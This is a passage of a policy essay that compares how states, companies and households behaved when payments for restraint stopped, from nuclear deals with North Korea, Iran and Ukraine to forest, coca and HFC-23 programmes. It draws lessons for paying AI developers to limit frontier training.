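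The opposing view is that North Korea was already cheating and the payer was reacting to that breach. Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department from 1995 to 2000, later said that American officials had known about the enrichment effort since 1998. North Korea denied making the admission of October 2002, but in 2010 it showed Hecker and other American visitors a working enrichment plant.

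The missing oil explains the timing of the plutonium restart much better than it explains the secret programme. North Korea began that programme while oil was still arriving and before the first reactor was due. It may have wanted insurance against an American default, or it may have wanted both the compensation and the bomb. Either motive would have led it to buy the same equipment at about the same time, so the purchases don't show which one it had.

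The agreement's wording made the second route, enrichment, easier. The freeze named only plutonium plants, which inspectors could watch. The agreement covered enrichment indirectly, by committing North Korea to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants, but nobody inspected for them.

North Korea used the threat to resume more successfully after a second shutdown. In July 2007 it closed the Yongbyon plants again in return for more fuel oil and other benefits, including removal from the American list of states that sponsor terrorism. In August 2008, still on the list, it stopped disabling the plants, and in September it had the IAEA remove its seals from the plutonium-extraction plant. The United States took North Korea off the list on October 11, and the disabling work resumed. By undoing part of the restraint, North Korea had obtained an overdue benefit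 in about two months. This worked partly because an American official could grant that benefit with a signature. The wider deal broke down within months over how to verify it, and the inspectors left in April 2009.

### Iran: a year of compliance after the sanctions returned

Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited its uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains under 1 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors generally use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and took out of service roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, the United Nations, the European Union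 and the United States were to lift their nuclear-related sanctions, and they did so in January 2016.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement on May 8, 2018, while the IAEA was still confirming that Iran had kept to it. American sanctions returned in August and November. They also penalised foreign companies that traded with Iran, so European firms left even though their governments wanted them to stay.

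France, Germany and the United Kingdom had promised to preserve Iran's economic benefits. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a clearing house that would let European exporters and importers settle accounts for trade with Iran without sending money across its border. It completed only one transaction, in March 2020, for medical goods worth about €500,000. The European Union had exported €10.8 billion of goods to Iran in 2017, more than 20,000 times as much. INSTEX's shareholders closed it in 2023. The European governments had promised trade that only private banks and companies could provide, and those firms valued the American market more than Iran's.

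Iran nevertheless kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the American withdrawal. It still hoped for European trade, and leaving at once would have united Europe with Washington. On the first anniversary of the withdrawal, Iran announced that it would start to reduce its compliance in steps, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore oil sales and banking.

On July 1, 2019, the IAEA (2019) measured Iran's stockpile at 205.0 kilograms of uranium, about 1 per cent over the limit, which was equivalent to 202.8 kilograms. A week later Iran went above the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit, and by the end of August it was enriching to 4.5 per cent. In September it dropped the restrictions on centrifuge research. The United States Institute of Peace described the breaches as reversible and too small to make much difference to the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb. Albright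 and Stricker (2019), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis*, estimated that this time had fallen by half a month. Metzler (2019) reported in *UN Atomic Watchdog* that Iran was still admitting inspectors and keeping within its limit for heavy water.

These small steps let Iran put pressure on the payers without giving up everything it could still trade, but they did not bring the money back. France proposed a $15 billion credit line that autumn, but it needed American consent and never opened. In January 2020 Iran said it would observe no limits on enrichment, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Iran could expand enrichment easily because it had kept its engineers and stored most of its idle centrifuges under IAEA monitoring. Its heavy-water reactor at Arak was harder to restore because workers had filled the core with concrete.

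### The sanctions of 2025 and the present position

The Security Council resolution that endorsed the JCPOA protected the other participants far better than Iran. Any participant could report "significant non-performance" by Iran, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A single permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Iran had no way to make the United States resume trade. Its remedy under the agreement was to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

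Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions, which returned on September 27. Russia and China reject the restoration as unlawful. The Russian representative argues in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* that the Western powers had lost the right to invoke the mechanism by breaking the deal themselves. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries have since vetoed an extension for the experts who were to monitor the sanctions. A state that fails to deliver promised benefits can thus weaken its own penalties years later, because other states may refuse to help enforce them.

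The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Under a new deal with Iran, a memorandum signed in June, the United States would lift its naval blockade, end sanctions on an agreed schedule and work with regional partners on a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion, according to the text an American official read out (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026, *Iran live updates*). Officials told reporters that Iran would get its frozen funds in phases tied to "verifiable milestones" and had not yet received any of the money (Turan, 2026, *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz*).

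Iran received one benefit immediately, waivers that let it sell its oil. But the two sides disagreed over who controlled shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran attacked vessels using a route it did not control. The United States revoked the waivers and restored the blockade, and the deal collapsed in less than a month (WTOP News, *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, 2026). The two sides had left the details of the nuclear restraint and the largest payments for a final agreement, so neither had begun.

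On November 12 Trump said that the United States did not need a deal. The next day the IAEA reported that it still could not verify where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily through six years of open breaches, until the attacks of June 2025. Since then, Iran has admitted them to the Bushehr power plant but not to the bombed sites. Vehicles have been moving regularly around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to keep the uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

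Iran remains a member of the NPT, although its parliament has put withdrawal on its agenda. In early December its president said Iran was still ready for dialogue, while Vice President Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to agree on a common message to Tehran (Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026)). Iran is not currently exchanging any nuclear restraint for sanctions relief.

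### Ukraine: the fuel came, the security did not

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, with the missiles and bombers to carry them. Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine also had no plant for making or servicing warheads, so keeping a usable arsenal would have taken money and time.

In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on an exchange in stages. Over the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel shipments and helped pay for dismantling the missiles. Both sides delivered, and each could see what the other had sent. If the fuel had not arrived, Ukraine would still have had most of the warheads.

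Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine with troops.

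The last warheads left Ukraine on June 1, 1996. Almost eighteen years later, in early 2014, Russia seized Crimea, and in 2022 it launched a full invasion. When Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, the American and British foreign ministers met the Ukrainian minister in Paris, but the Russian minister did not join them. Russia had broken its assurances, while the United States and the United Kingdom had neither attacked Ukraine nor promised to fight for it, although many Ukrainians had understood the assurances to mean more than the text said.

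By then Ukraine had already given up its warheads, so it could not respond by withholding them. It has reactors, uranium and a missile industry, but it would need an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make bomb material. Building one during a war would take years, put its Western support at risk and invite attack. The two forms of compensation differed mainly in timing. Ukraine received the fuel while it was still handing over warheads, but the promise of security had to hold indefinitely after it had handed over the last one. Russia, which received the warheads, was also the state most tempted to break that promise.

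It is less certain that keeping the weapons would have made Ukraine safer. Russia might have acted before Ukraine gained control of them, and Western governments had made good relations and aid conditional on giving them up. Even so, a state considering a similar exchange today can see what happened to Ukraine, and will probably demand more in return for permanent disarmament.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: was it an exchange?

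The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and all other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires every member to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

Stafford and Trager see the treaty's fundamental bargain as civil technology in return for restraint, and they treat it as a model for AI. They argue that help with civil nuclear technology was an important factor in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have, though Stafford and Trager accept that alliances with nuclear powers account for some of this restraint.

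Others see the treaty mainly as a pact among states that each wanted their neighbours not to have nuclear weapons. Most members have never had a nuclear power station, and few have treated that as a reason to leave. In 2008 suppliers also exempted India, which has never joined the treaty and has tested weapons, from their usual ban on nuclear trade with such countries. If non-members can get nuclear technology and many members stay without it, access to it can't be what keeps most members in the treaty. It probably mattered more to the smaller group of states that had both an interest in weapons and the industry to build reactors, and those states most resemble today's AI developers.

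Article IV also sets no quantities or dates, so a member could hardly prove that another had failed to deliver. The non-nuclear members could once press for more by threatening not to renew the treaty, which was due to run for 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for new political promises, including a complete ban on nuclear tests and efforts towards a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. The test-ban treaty has not come into force, and the Middle East has no such zone. Members have protested at one conference after another, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

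Civil nuclear help can also undermine the restraint it is meant to reward. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, after promising to use both peacefully. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann found that countries receiving more civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly when they faced military threats. Critics replied that the danger comes mainly from a few sensitive technologies, such as enrichment and reprocessing, and that governments already interested in a bomb may seek civil help.

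Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, adds a reason why civil nuclear help might strengthen restraint. A country with nuclear power stations attracts closer scrutiny and has more to lose if foreign suppliers cut off its fuel. Fuel supplied year by year is therefore better compensation than a plant the recipient can run alone. Similarly, anyone compensating an AI developer would be safer renting it computing power than delivering chips.

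### When treaty law releases an unpaid state

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) has a rule much like the one for contracts. Under Article 60, a *material breach* of a treaty between two states lets the other state suspend or end it, wholly or in part. A breach is material if it is a repudiation that the convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Delivering oil late would probably not be a material breach, but a final refusal to supply any might be.

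It is harder to leave a treaty over a breach when the treaty has many members. If one member commits a material breach, the others may expel it or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A member especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other member may suspend its own obligations only if the breach radically changes the position of every party, as secret rearmament under a disarmament treaty might. Failure to deliver aid to one member would seldom have that effect. A state invoking a breach must also normally give three months' written notice, and seek a peaceful settlement if another member objects.

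Article 60 applies only to treaties, meaning written agreements that states intend international law to govern. Governments often prefer a political commitment because they can conclude it quickly, without a vote in parliament. The State Department described both the Agreed Framework and the JCPOA as political commitments, although parts of the Security Council resolution supporting the JCPOA were binding. If the benefit promised under a political commitment doesn't arrive, the restrained state can resume the restricted activity at once without legally breaching that commitment. But it has no legal claim to the benefit, and the state that promised it can leave just as easily. Iran had to rely on a 1955 friendship treaty to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice. In October 2018 the court ordered Washington to let humanitarian goods through, and the United States announced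 the same day that it was ending the treaty.

A political deal can also accompany a binding one. North Korea told the IAEA in December 2002 that it had accepted the freeze under its deal with the United States, not under any agreement with the agency. The IAEA replied that North Korea's duties under the NPT continued whether or not the oil came. To end those duties, North Korea had to withdraw from the treaty, which requires three months' notice. It claimed that it had already served all but a day of that period in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal, and declared itself free of the treaty on January 11, 2003. Splitting a bargain into two agreements can therefore keep a state bound when the promised benefits don't arrive, as it can a company under a domestic contract, but only until the state decides to disregard its obligations.

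Under LawAI's proposed deal, China would ban recursive self-improvement (RSI) and receive chips. If the two countries signed it as a treaty and the United States withheld the chips altogether, China would have a strong case under Article 60 for suspending the ban. If the deal were only a political commitment, China could resume RSI sooner, but the next American president could also cancel the chip deliveries without breaking a treaty.

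### What carries over to AI

The failures to deliver promised benefits are the part of this record that applies most directly to AI agreements. Congress kept KEDO short of money, a new president abandoned the JCPOA, and European governments could not make private banks trade with Iran. A government that promised a developer chips, cloud access or annual grants would also depend on legislatures, successors and companies to keep its promise. The Ukrainian exchange is a more encouraging precedent because each side delivered while the other still had something to withhold.

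An AI developer could resume banned work much faster than a nuclear state. North Korea needed about two months to restart a small reactor that it had kept in working order. Iran took almost two years from its first breach to reach 60 per cent enrichment, though it chose to go slowly. A developer that still had its chips and engineers could start a forbidden training run within a day and finish it in weeks or months. A payer would have little time to correct a missed payment once the developer had lost patience. A developer that had given up its chips would be in a position closer to Ukraine's.

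Waiting is also more damaging in AI. A bomb design from 1945 would still work, so a state that freezes its programme for eight years can return to roughly where it was. A developer that stops for two years returns with an outdated model and must catch up with rivals that kept going. North Korea and Iran could tolerate late or missing benefits for years partly because nuclear technology moves slowly. Their patience is weak evidence that an AI company would be as patient, unless the limit applied to its rivals too.

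Violations are easier to detect in nuclear agreements than they would be in AI agreements. The IAEA could detect that Iran's uranium stockpile was 2.2 kilograms over its limit because uranium can be weighed and comes from plants that inspectors know. Inspectors could look for large training runs if they knew where the chips were, but a developer might divide a run between sites or rent computing power abroad. Research into better algorithms needs far fewer chips and leaves little for inspectors to see. A limit on training runs alone would leave developers free to pursue that research, much as the freeze on North Korea's plutonium program left uranium enrichment open.

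A developer that was not paid as promised could only partly copy Iran's approach of small, announced breaches. It could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP by 10 per cent and offer to return to compliance once the money arrived. Iran, however, could reverse its breaches by diluting the extra uranium or shipping it abroad while inspectors watched. A developer that deleted its new model could not easily prove that it had kept no copy, and its engineers would remember what they had learned in training it.

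## What people did when payments for restraint stopped: measured cases

Programmes that pay people to leave land alone involve thousands of households, so researchers can compare people whose money stopped with similar people who never received any. Nuclear bargains are harder to compare because only a few governments have made them, and each had its own reasons for staying or leaving. Much of the best evidence comes from Latin America, where several land programmes ran out of money. Evidence about firms comes from a scheme that paid chemical companies to destroy a greenhouse gas, and evidence about states comes from a forest agreement between Norway and Indonesia.

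### Ecuador's highlands: grazing stayed low

In 2009 Ecuador began paying indigenous communities to protect the páramo, a high grassland that regulates the region's water. The communities signed 20-year contracts to graze fewer animals on their common land and to stop farming and hunting there, in return for a collective payment twice a year. In 2015 the programme lost its funding. It dismissed its field staff, missed three payments in a row and told the communities almost nothing for about a year and a half. Each community lost between $17,068 and $56,602. Payments resumed in April 2017, but the government paid only part of what it owed. In 2018 it still owed at least one payment to every community that researchers studied.

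The researchers compared six paid communities with five that had been on an informal waiting list but never joined because the money ran out. They interviewed 399 households in 2013 and 472 in 2018, and in 2013 they also asked about grazing in 2008.

Just over half the households in both groups grazed animals on the páramo before the programme began. By 2018 fewer than 5 per cent did so in the paid communities, while in the others the share ranged from 9 to 81 per cent. Grazing had declined there too, so the programme does not account for the whole fall. After adjusting for differences between households, the researchers attributed a drop of about 20 percentage points over ten years to the programme. About 12 points came before 2013, while payments were arriving. Between 2013 and 2018, a period that included the missed payments, the gap widened by another 6 points. Inspectors who walked across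 the paid communities' land found signs of grazing at 3.9 per cent of their sample points in 2013 and 1.6 per cent in 2018, so the households' answers were probably honest.

The households cared about the money. In the two communities with the largest payments ($786 and $634 per household a year), about two-thirds of those interviewed said they had lost trust in the programme. Both communities still had some of the largest declines in grazing.

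The interviews suggest why. Because of the programme, 41 per cent of households had sold the animals they grazed on the páramo and would have had to buy new ones to start again. Another 42 per cent had moved their animals to lower land. The communities had written the grazing rules themselves, and 74 per cent of households still supported them in 2018, compared with 79 per cent in 2013. Most communities had also invested some of the money in dairy farming at lower altitudes or tourism, so fewer families needed the high pasture.

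The researchers could not test any of these explanations, because herd sales, local rules and new income all appeared in the same communities, and there was no similar programme without them for comparison. Households may also have held back because they hoped to be paid in full if they kept to their contracts. That hope could fade, and the last survey came only three years after the payments first stopped.

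### Ecuador's Amazon: forest near roads lost its protection

The same national programme, Socio Bosque, also pays landowners in the Amazon to keep their forest. In *What happens when the money runs out?*, Etchart, Freire and colleagues (2020) followed 63 private landowners through an unexpected two-year interruption in payments and compared them with similar landowners who had never enrolled.

While payments were arriving, the programme reduced yearly forest loss on enrolled plots by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, according to earlier work summarised in *Permanence of avoided deforestation in a Transamazon REDD+ initiative (Pará, Brazil)* (Carrilho, Demarchi and colleagues, 2022). During the interruption, enrolled landowners on remote plots continued to clear less forest than their unenrolled counterparts, but on plots close to roads or oil wells, forest loss returned to about the rate on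 unenrolled land.

A road makes it cheaper to take timber and crops to market, so landowners near roads give up more by leaving the trees standing. They therefore needed the payment more, and their response fits the stay-or-resume formula. The remote landowners' behaviour is harder to explain. They gave up little by holding back, but their unenrolled neighbours would also have given up little, and they cleared more. Fear may be part of the explanation. In 40 interviews and 26 focus groups, Etchart and colleagues found that landowners were deeply unsure of their rights under the contract, and someone who does not know whether an unpaid contract still binds him may keep to it in case it does.

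An average over all 63 landowners would have hidden this difference. But splitting them by location leaves small groups, so the study is better evidence that temptation matters than of how much it matters.

### Brazil and Guyana: clearing after the last payment

IPAM, a Brazilian environmental organisation, offered 350 households near the Transamazon highway up to 1,600 reais ($725) a year to keep forest on their land and farm without fire. The households signed contracts in early 2013 and received quarterly payments from 2014 until 2017, when the Amazon Fund refused to renew the project's financing. An earlier federal programme had enrolled the same households from 2003 to 2006 but paid them for only six months.

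Carrilho and colleagues interviewed 52 participating households and 46 households in comparison communities in 2010, 2014 and 2019. By early 2014, before the first payment had arrived, the participating households had kept forest on an extra 8 to 10 per cent of their land, or about 6 to 8 hectares each. They had apparently cleared less in the dry season of 2013 because they expected to be paid, even though the previous programme had let them down.

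People can respond to the end of payments in several ways, as Carrilho and Wunder (2023), in *What happens after conservation payments stop?*, set out:

- They go on clearing less than they would have done without the programme.
- They return to the normal pace, so the forest already saved remains as a lasting gain.
- They clear faster than normal until the gain has gone.
- They clear faster than normal and do not stop there, so the forest ends up smaller than if nobody had ever paid them.

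Carrilho and Wunder report that participants in Brazil went back to clearing forest at the normal pace after payments ended but kept the forest they had saved, though the evidence that the saved forest survived is weaker than this suggests. Between 2014 and 2019, participants lost about 2 percentage points more forest cover than similar comparison households, but the standard error implies a range from 7 points less to 11 points more. An extra loss of 11 points would have erased the whole gain. The comparison also mixes about three years with payments and two without, because there was no survey in 2017.

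Results elsewhere vary. In Uganda, landowners whose payments had ended cleared forest at about the same rate as a control group and did not clear extra to catch up. Carrilho and Wunder also cite a case from Sumatra in which the programme may have left the forest worse off. Moros et al. (2022) tested the fear that payment destroys people's willingness to conserve for free. In their field experiment, Colombian farmers conserved no less after payments stopped than before the payments began.

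Norway agreed to pay Guyana $250 million if it kept deforestation low for five years, and the payments ended on schedule. *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss*, by Anand Roopsind and colleagues, estimates that tree loss from 2010 to 2015 was 35 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019) reports that tree loss more than doubled after that period.

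Guyana's forestry commission disputes the increase. Its sharper satellite images show that deforestation stayed low, and it blames much of the apparent loss in 2016 and 2017 on trees killed by El Niño. Both sets of data show low losses in 2018. Small-scale gold mining causes more than four-fifths of Guyana's deforestation, and the economist Tim Laing told Mongabay that little of Norway's money had been spent inside the country. It is therefore unclear how the payments, or their end, would have affected the miners.

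### Colombia: most families kept their word, and coca still spread

Colombia's programme for replacing coca, the crop used to make cocaine, is a much larger case of a government failing to pay. It grew out of the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas and enrolled 99,097 families. Each family had to uproot all its coca first and was then to receive 36 million pesos over two years, about a third of it in cash and the rest as technical help, seeds, tools and farm projects.

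Only 3.5 per cent of families had received the full package by the end of President Iván Duque's government in August 2022, according to a study by the Colombian research group Fundación Ideas para la Paz, reported in Blu Radio's *Cerca de 80.000 familias siguen esperando que el Estado cumpla la sustitución*. The next government renegotiated what it owed and raised the figure to 58.7 per cent of the families still active. The other 32,829 were still waiting in July 2026 (Infobae's *Sustitución de coca en Colombia* (2026) gives the same count). In one district, Río Mejicano, some 348 families never received a payment and no farm project began, according to SOAS University of London.

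The families kept to the agreement far better than the state did. InSight Crime's *A Death Foretold* reports United Nations figures from around the start of 2019, when at least 40,000 families had received no money. Of the enrolled families, 94 per cent had done what they promised, and they had uprooted almost 35,000 hectares of coca. Coca had returned to only 0.6 per cent of that area, compared with 35 per cent where the authorities had destroyed the crop by force. El Espectador's *Coca, aspersión y sustitución* gives a later UN figure of 5 per cent for replanting.

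Farmers had reasons not to replant, even though coca pays well and can be harvested three or four times a year. They would have had to wait for new bushes to grow, and a family caught replanting would have risked the benefits it was still owed. Many expected to receive those benefits. In a survey by the research project Drugs & (dis)order, more than 60 per cent of participants still believed that the state would comply, only 14 per cent regretted enrolling, and 90 per cent knew of no family that had replanted.

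This trust had limits. Correio Braziliense interviewed a farmer named Perea for *O fazendeiro que quis abandonar o narcotráfico na Colômbia, mas não pôde* (2026). He had replaced his coca with cassava and bananas, but much of the promised help never came, and without roads he struggled to sell his crops. In 2024 he went back to coca. His case cannot show how many others did the same, but the low replanting figures cover the programme's early years, and families still waiting in 2026 had far less reason for hope. The UN figures also cover only enrolled plots, so they would miss a family that planted somewhere else.

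Some people left the programme without returning to coca. Government evaluators ran behavioural experiments with 236 current and former participants. Those who were more patient were less likely to have stayed in the programme, but also less likely to take part in the coca economy.

National coca cultivation still rose, from 48,189 hectares in 2013 to 171,494 in 2017. In *Coca-based local growth*, Marin, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) attribute the rise to a badly designed announcement in May 2014, when the government and the FARC said that a coming substitution programme would favour communities that grew coca, but gave few details. Farmers who wanted to qualify therefore had a reason to plant coca. By another estimate, the announcement added about 40,000 hectares, roughly half of the increase in the year that followed. President Gustavo Petro put the total at 262,000 hectares for 2024,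 according to Valora Analitik's *Gobierno reporta 8.584 hectáreas de coca erradicadas voluntariamente y 41.000 en transición*.

Replanting by participants can account for little of this growth. Families in the programme uprooted 46,008 hectares of coca between 2017 and 2022. If coca returned to 5 per cent of that land, it would cover about 2,300 hectares, less than 1 per cent of the national total. Most of the new coca must have come from people outside the programme, or from land the inspectors did not check. Participants mostly kept to the restraint they had accepted, but this did not reduce the country's coca.

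A successor programme, launched in April 2025, lets families keep their coca temporarily while they build up other income. Support has again been slow to arrive. By June 2026, 90 per cent of the approved families had received their first payment, but only 7,657 of about 32,000 had received the first delivery for their farm projects (Blu Radio).

### HFC-23: companies that were paid to destroy a gas

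HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for non-stick plastics. Factories can burn the gas cheaply or release it at no cost. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries promised not to release the gas and earned credits for burning it, which they sold to buyers in richer countries.

The scheme counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, a factory earned €117,000 for destroying a tonne of the gas, which it could do for roughly €2,000. A plant might produce three tonnes of HFC-23 with every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, and the credits from those three tonnes could be worth more than the refrigerant. The ozone treaty's fund, by contrast, pays only the agreed extra cost of a change.

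Like Colombian farmers who planted coca to qualify for payments, some plants made more of the waste gas HFC-23 so they could be paid to destroy it. The scheme limited credits to older plants and capped the amount of gas that could earn them. Even so, monitoring data from two plants showed that they produced less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits than when they could. In Russia, plants under a sister scheme raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels after the authorities dropped similar safeguards.

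Payments to most plants stopped around 2013. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits that May, and prices had already collapsed. The factories still had working incinerators, but running them now cost money and earned nothing. China subsidised destruction of the gas for several years from 2014. In October 2016, India ordered its producers to destroy the gas at their own expense.

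Global emissions, estimated from atmospheric measurements, were about 9,600 tonnes in 2009, when the scheme was paying, and about 14,500 tonnes in 2014. Based on reports from China and India, emissions should have dropped to about 2,400 tonnes by 2017. Measured emissions in 2018 were 15,900 tonnes, the highest on record at that time. Some factories must have been releasing gas that was counted as destroyed in official reports.

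The end of payments explains only part of this rise. Emissions were already growing before 2013 because companies had built new plants that were never eligible for credits. Nobody knows how many of the formerly paid plants switched off their incinerators, because global measurements cannot show which factory released the gas. Those plants had a commercial reason to switch them off, since doing so saved money.

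### Norway and Indonesia: ending the agreement but keeping the restraint

In 2010 Norway pledged $1 billion to Indonesia, mostly for verified cuts in emissions from deforestation. Indonesia responded in 2011 with a moratorium, initially covering 69 million hectares, on new licences to convert primary forest and peatland into plantations and logging areas. Companies that already held licences could keep using them.

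Ten years later, Indonesia had still not received its first payment for results. The two governments had agreed that Indonesia cut its emissions by 11.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2017, and at $5 a tonne Norway owed about $56 million. On September 10, 2021, Indonesia ended the agreement. Its foreign ministry cited the lack of concrete progress towards payment, and Indonesian officials complained that Norway kept adding requirements. Norway replied that talks on a legal arrangement for transferring the money were going well. Both accounts may be accurate. Norway had not refused to pay, but after eleven years it was still discussing how to transfer the first instalment, which gave Indonesia little reason to count on the rest.

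Norway was also getting a bargain. *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* (Groom, Palmer and Sileci, 2022) compares forest inside the moratorium with similar forest outside it, and estimates that the moratorium saved between 117,000 and 150,000 hectares of dryland forest by 2018 and had no measurable effect on peatland. That is a small effect for so large an area, but the emissions avoided from 2011 to 2017 were worth around $300 million or more at the agreed price, over five times what Norway had offered for 2017 alone.

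Groom and colleagues also criticise how the two governments calculated the payment. The governments compared deforestation in 2017 with the average from 2006 to 2016, so a wet year with few fires could look like a policy success. District governments, which granted many of the licences, had no agreed share of the money. Norway's promise therefore gave the national government a reason to limit deforestation, but gave a much weaker one to the officials being asked to turn companies away.

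The moratorium, which Indonesia had made permanent in 2019, stayed in force after the agreement ended. Official figures show net deforestation of about 462,000 hectares in 2018–19, 115,000 in 2019–20, 114,000 in 2020–21 and 104,000 in 2021–22, the year Indonesia left the agreement. But independent satellite data show losses of primary forest rising from about 203,000 hectares in 2021 to 230,000 in 2022 and 292,000 in 2023, though the 2023 loss was still less than a third of the 2016 peak. A separate three-year freeze on new palm-oil licences expired in September 2021, days after Indonesia left the agreement, and the government did not renew it. The freeze was always due to end then, so the timing is weak evidence of retaliation.

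Indonesia had its own reasons to keep the moratorium. It had promised under the Paris climate agreement to cut emissions, and it wanted to avoid more fires and smoke like those of 2015. The $56 million was also small beside an industry that exported more than $20 billion of palm oil a year, so going without it was unlikely to make Indonesia end a moratorium that the money probably could not have bought.

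An agreement and the restraint it pays for can each end without the other. Indonesia renounced its agreement but kept its moratorium, while landowners near roads in Ecuador cleared forest when their contracts were still formally in force. A payer therefore can't infer from an AI developer's notice of termination that the developer has started a forbidden training run, or from an uncancelled contract that it is complying.

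Norway and Indonesia signed a new agreement in September 2022. Norway paid the $56 million later that year and announced another $100 million in 2023. Indonesia received its overdue payment within about 15 months of ending the earlier agreement, without giving up the moratorium. Ending the agreement turned a slow administrative matter into a diplomatic problem for Norway, though the talks that Norway described might have produced the money anyway.

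### Why some restraints survived

The table compares the cases by the cost of restarting the restrained activity, support for the restraint among those who had to keep it, and outside incentives to break it.

| Case | Restart cost | Local support | Outside temptation | After payments stopped or failed to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador, highlands | High for households that had sold their animals | Strong | Low and falling | Grazing stayed low |
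| Ecuador, remote Amazon | Low | Unclear | Low | Landowners still cleared less than others |
| Ecuador, Amazon near roads | Low | Unclear | High | Clearing returned to the normal rate |
| Brazil | Low | Mixed | High | Clearing returned to the normal rate |
| Colombia, participants | Moderate | Fairly strong | High | Few replanted in the early years |
| HFC-23 plants | None | Weak | Modest but constant | Global emissions rose to a record |
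| Indonesia | Low | Strong nationally, weak in districts | High | Indonesia ended the deal but kept the moratorium |

Temptation has the clearest effect, because the two groups in Ecuador's Amazon were in the same programme, lost their payments at the same time, and differed mainly in how much they could earn by clearing land. The evidence on restart costs is more circumstantial. The highland households that had sold their herds did not return to grazing, while the factories could resume emissions by turning off a machine, but these cases also differ in almost every other way.

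Colombia fits the pattern least well. Its participants were strongly tempted to replant coca, but most held off for years without being paid, and the UN found less replanting than one would expect from the restart costs and the temptation. They probably held off partly because they still hoped to be paid, and partly because they feared forced eradication and wanted to escape the violence of the coca trade.

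What the payments bought also seems to matter. From 2003 to 2008, a World Bank project paid farmers in Quindío, Colombia, to plant trees and shrubs in their pastures. Carrilho and colleagues note that most of these plantings were still there four years after the last payment because they earned the farmers money. The Brazilian project also offered free supplies and advice for producing cocoa, vegetables and other goods. But 52 per cent of participants said they had taken up none of these activities between 2014 and 2019, and clearing forest remained their best way to earn more. Similarly, an AI developer that used its compensation to build a business in permitted products would have less reason to resume the restricted work when the money stopped.

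### How much this says about AI companies

An AI developer near the frontier resembles the landowner beside the road because it has a large market at hand and can resume quickly as long as it keeps its engineers and chips. If its payments stopped for two years, the Ecuadorian results suggest that it would resume development at about the pace of developers that had never agreed to hold back. A developer that had dispersed its research team and moved into another business would be more like the highland households.

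Farmers differ from AI companies in ways that probably made them more patient. A family that leaves its forest standing loses income but, unlike a developer, does not fall behind when a neighbour clears theirs. The highland communities also made their rules in public meetings and could see one another's animals, so cheating was easy to spot and embarrassing. Some AI researchers would like their industry to slow down, but company boards are not accountable to them in the way village leaders are to villagers.

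The chemical companies are a better comparison for how a firm's management behaves. They treated payment as a price, produced more of what earned it, and had no commercial reason to keep limiting emissions once the payments stopped. They were also easier to restrain by law than an AI developer would be, because a regulator can inspect an incinerator. Even so, emissions reached a record after two governments had taken over the task of limiting them.

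Colombia's low replanting rate would be less reassuring in AI, even if developers resumed at the same rate. If 5 per cent of coca farmers replant, the programme keeps 95 per cent of its benefit. If five leading developers each have a 5 per cent chance of resuming after a default, and they decide independently, there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one will resume. Their decisions would not be independent, because once one developer resumed, the others would lose more by waiting.

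## Contract terms that protect against late or missing payment

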